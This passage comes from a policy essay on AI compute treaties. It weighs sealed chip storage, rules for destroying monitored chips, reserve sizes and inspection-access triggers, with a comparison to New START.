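Sealed storage would avoid some of this waste. The parties could lock up most of their chips under inspection and release them in stages as the monitoring equipment was shown to work. If it never worked, they could destroy the remaining chips. This would preserve the choice Davidson wants without losing the existing chips. If the deal collapsed early, owners would break the seals and recover their whole stock, so the race would be faster than if the chips had been destroyed. But they would still have no more chips than at the beginning, whereas a collapse of Plan A could release a hundred times as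 many.

Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same. Domestic laws would provide some protection under either kind of agreement, because they would not lapse automatically if the treaty did. A government that wanted to race ahead on AI would have to repeal them, or at least stop enforcing them, which might give other countries some warning.

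#### A duty to destroy monitored chips

An agreement can also require from the first day that monitored chips be destroyed if a set trigger occurs. Plan A already does this for new chips, though its trigger is the end of the deal rather than a level of AI ability. The parties could extend the requirement to old chips by making the reserves smaller. If each side's reserve were a tenth of its stock before the deal, people could use all the monitored chips while the deal lasted, and a collapse would leave the world in much the same position as destroying 90% of the chips would.

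A smaller reserve makes the threat less believable to a rival, because the government would lose more by carrying it out, but a larger reserve leaves more compute for the race that follows. No published version of the plan settles on a size.

A treaty could also require the owner of a data centre to destroy its chips if inspectors could not enter for an agreed number of days. If the owner refused, the rival government could stop sending permission codes. Both governments would know whether inspectors had been inside, so they would avoid most arguments about what a model can do. The clause would also address a problem with New START, which remained in existence but did little for three years after Russia suspended its participation. Three years without inspection would be far too long for AI.

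The time the parties had to try to settle a dispute over access would depend on how much compute the deal had allowed. If the deal had held the stock of compute at its starting level and an intelligence explosion took a year, they could spend a month on it. With a hundred times the compute they would have a few days, and on Davidson's figures for 2040, only hours.
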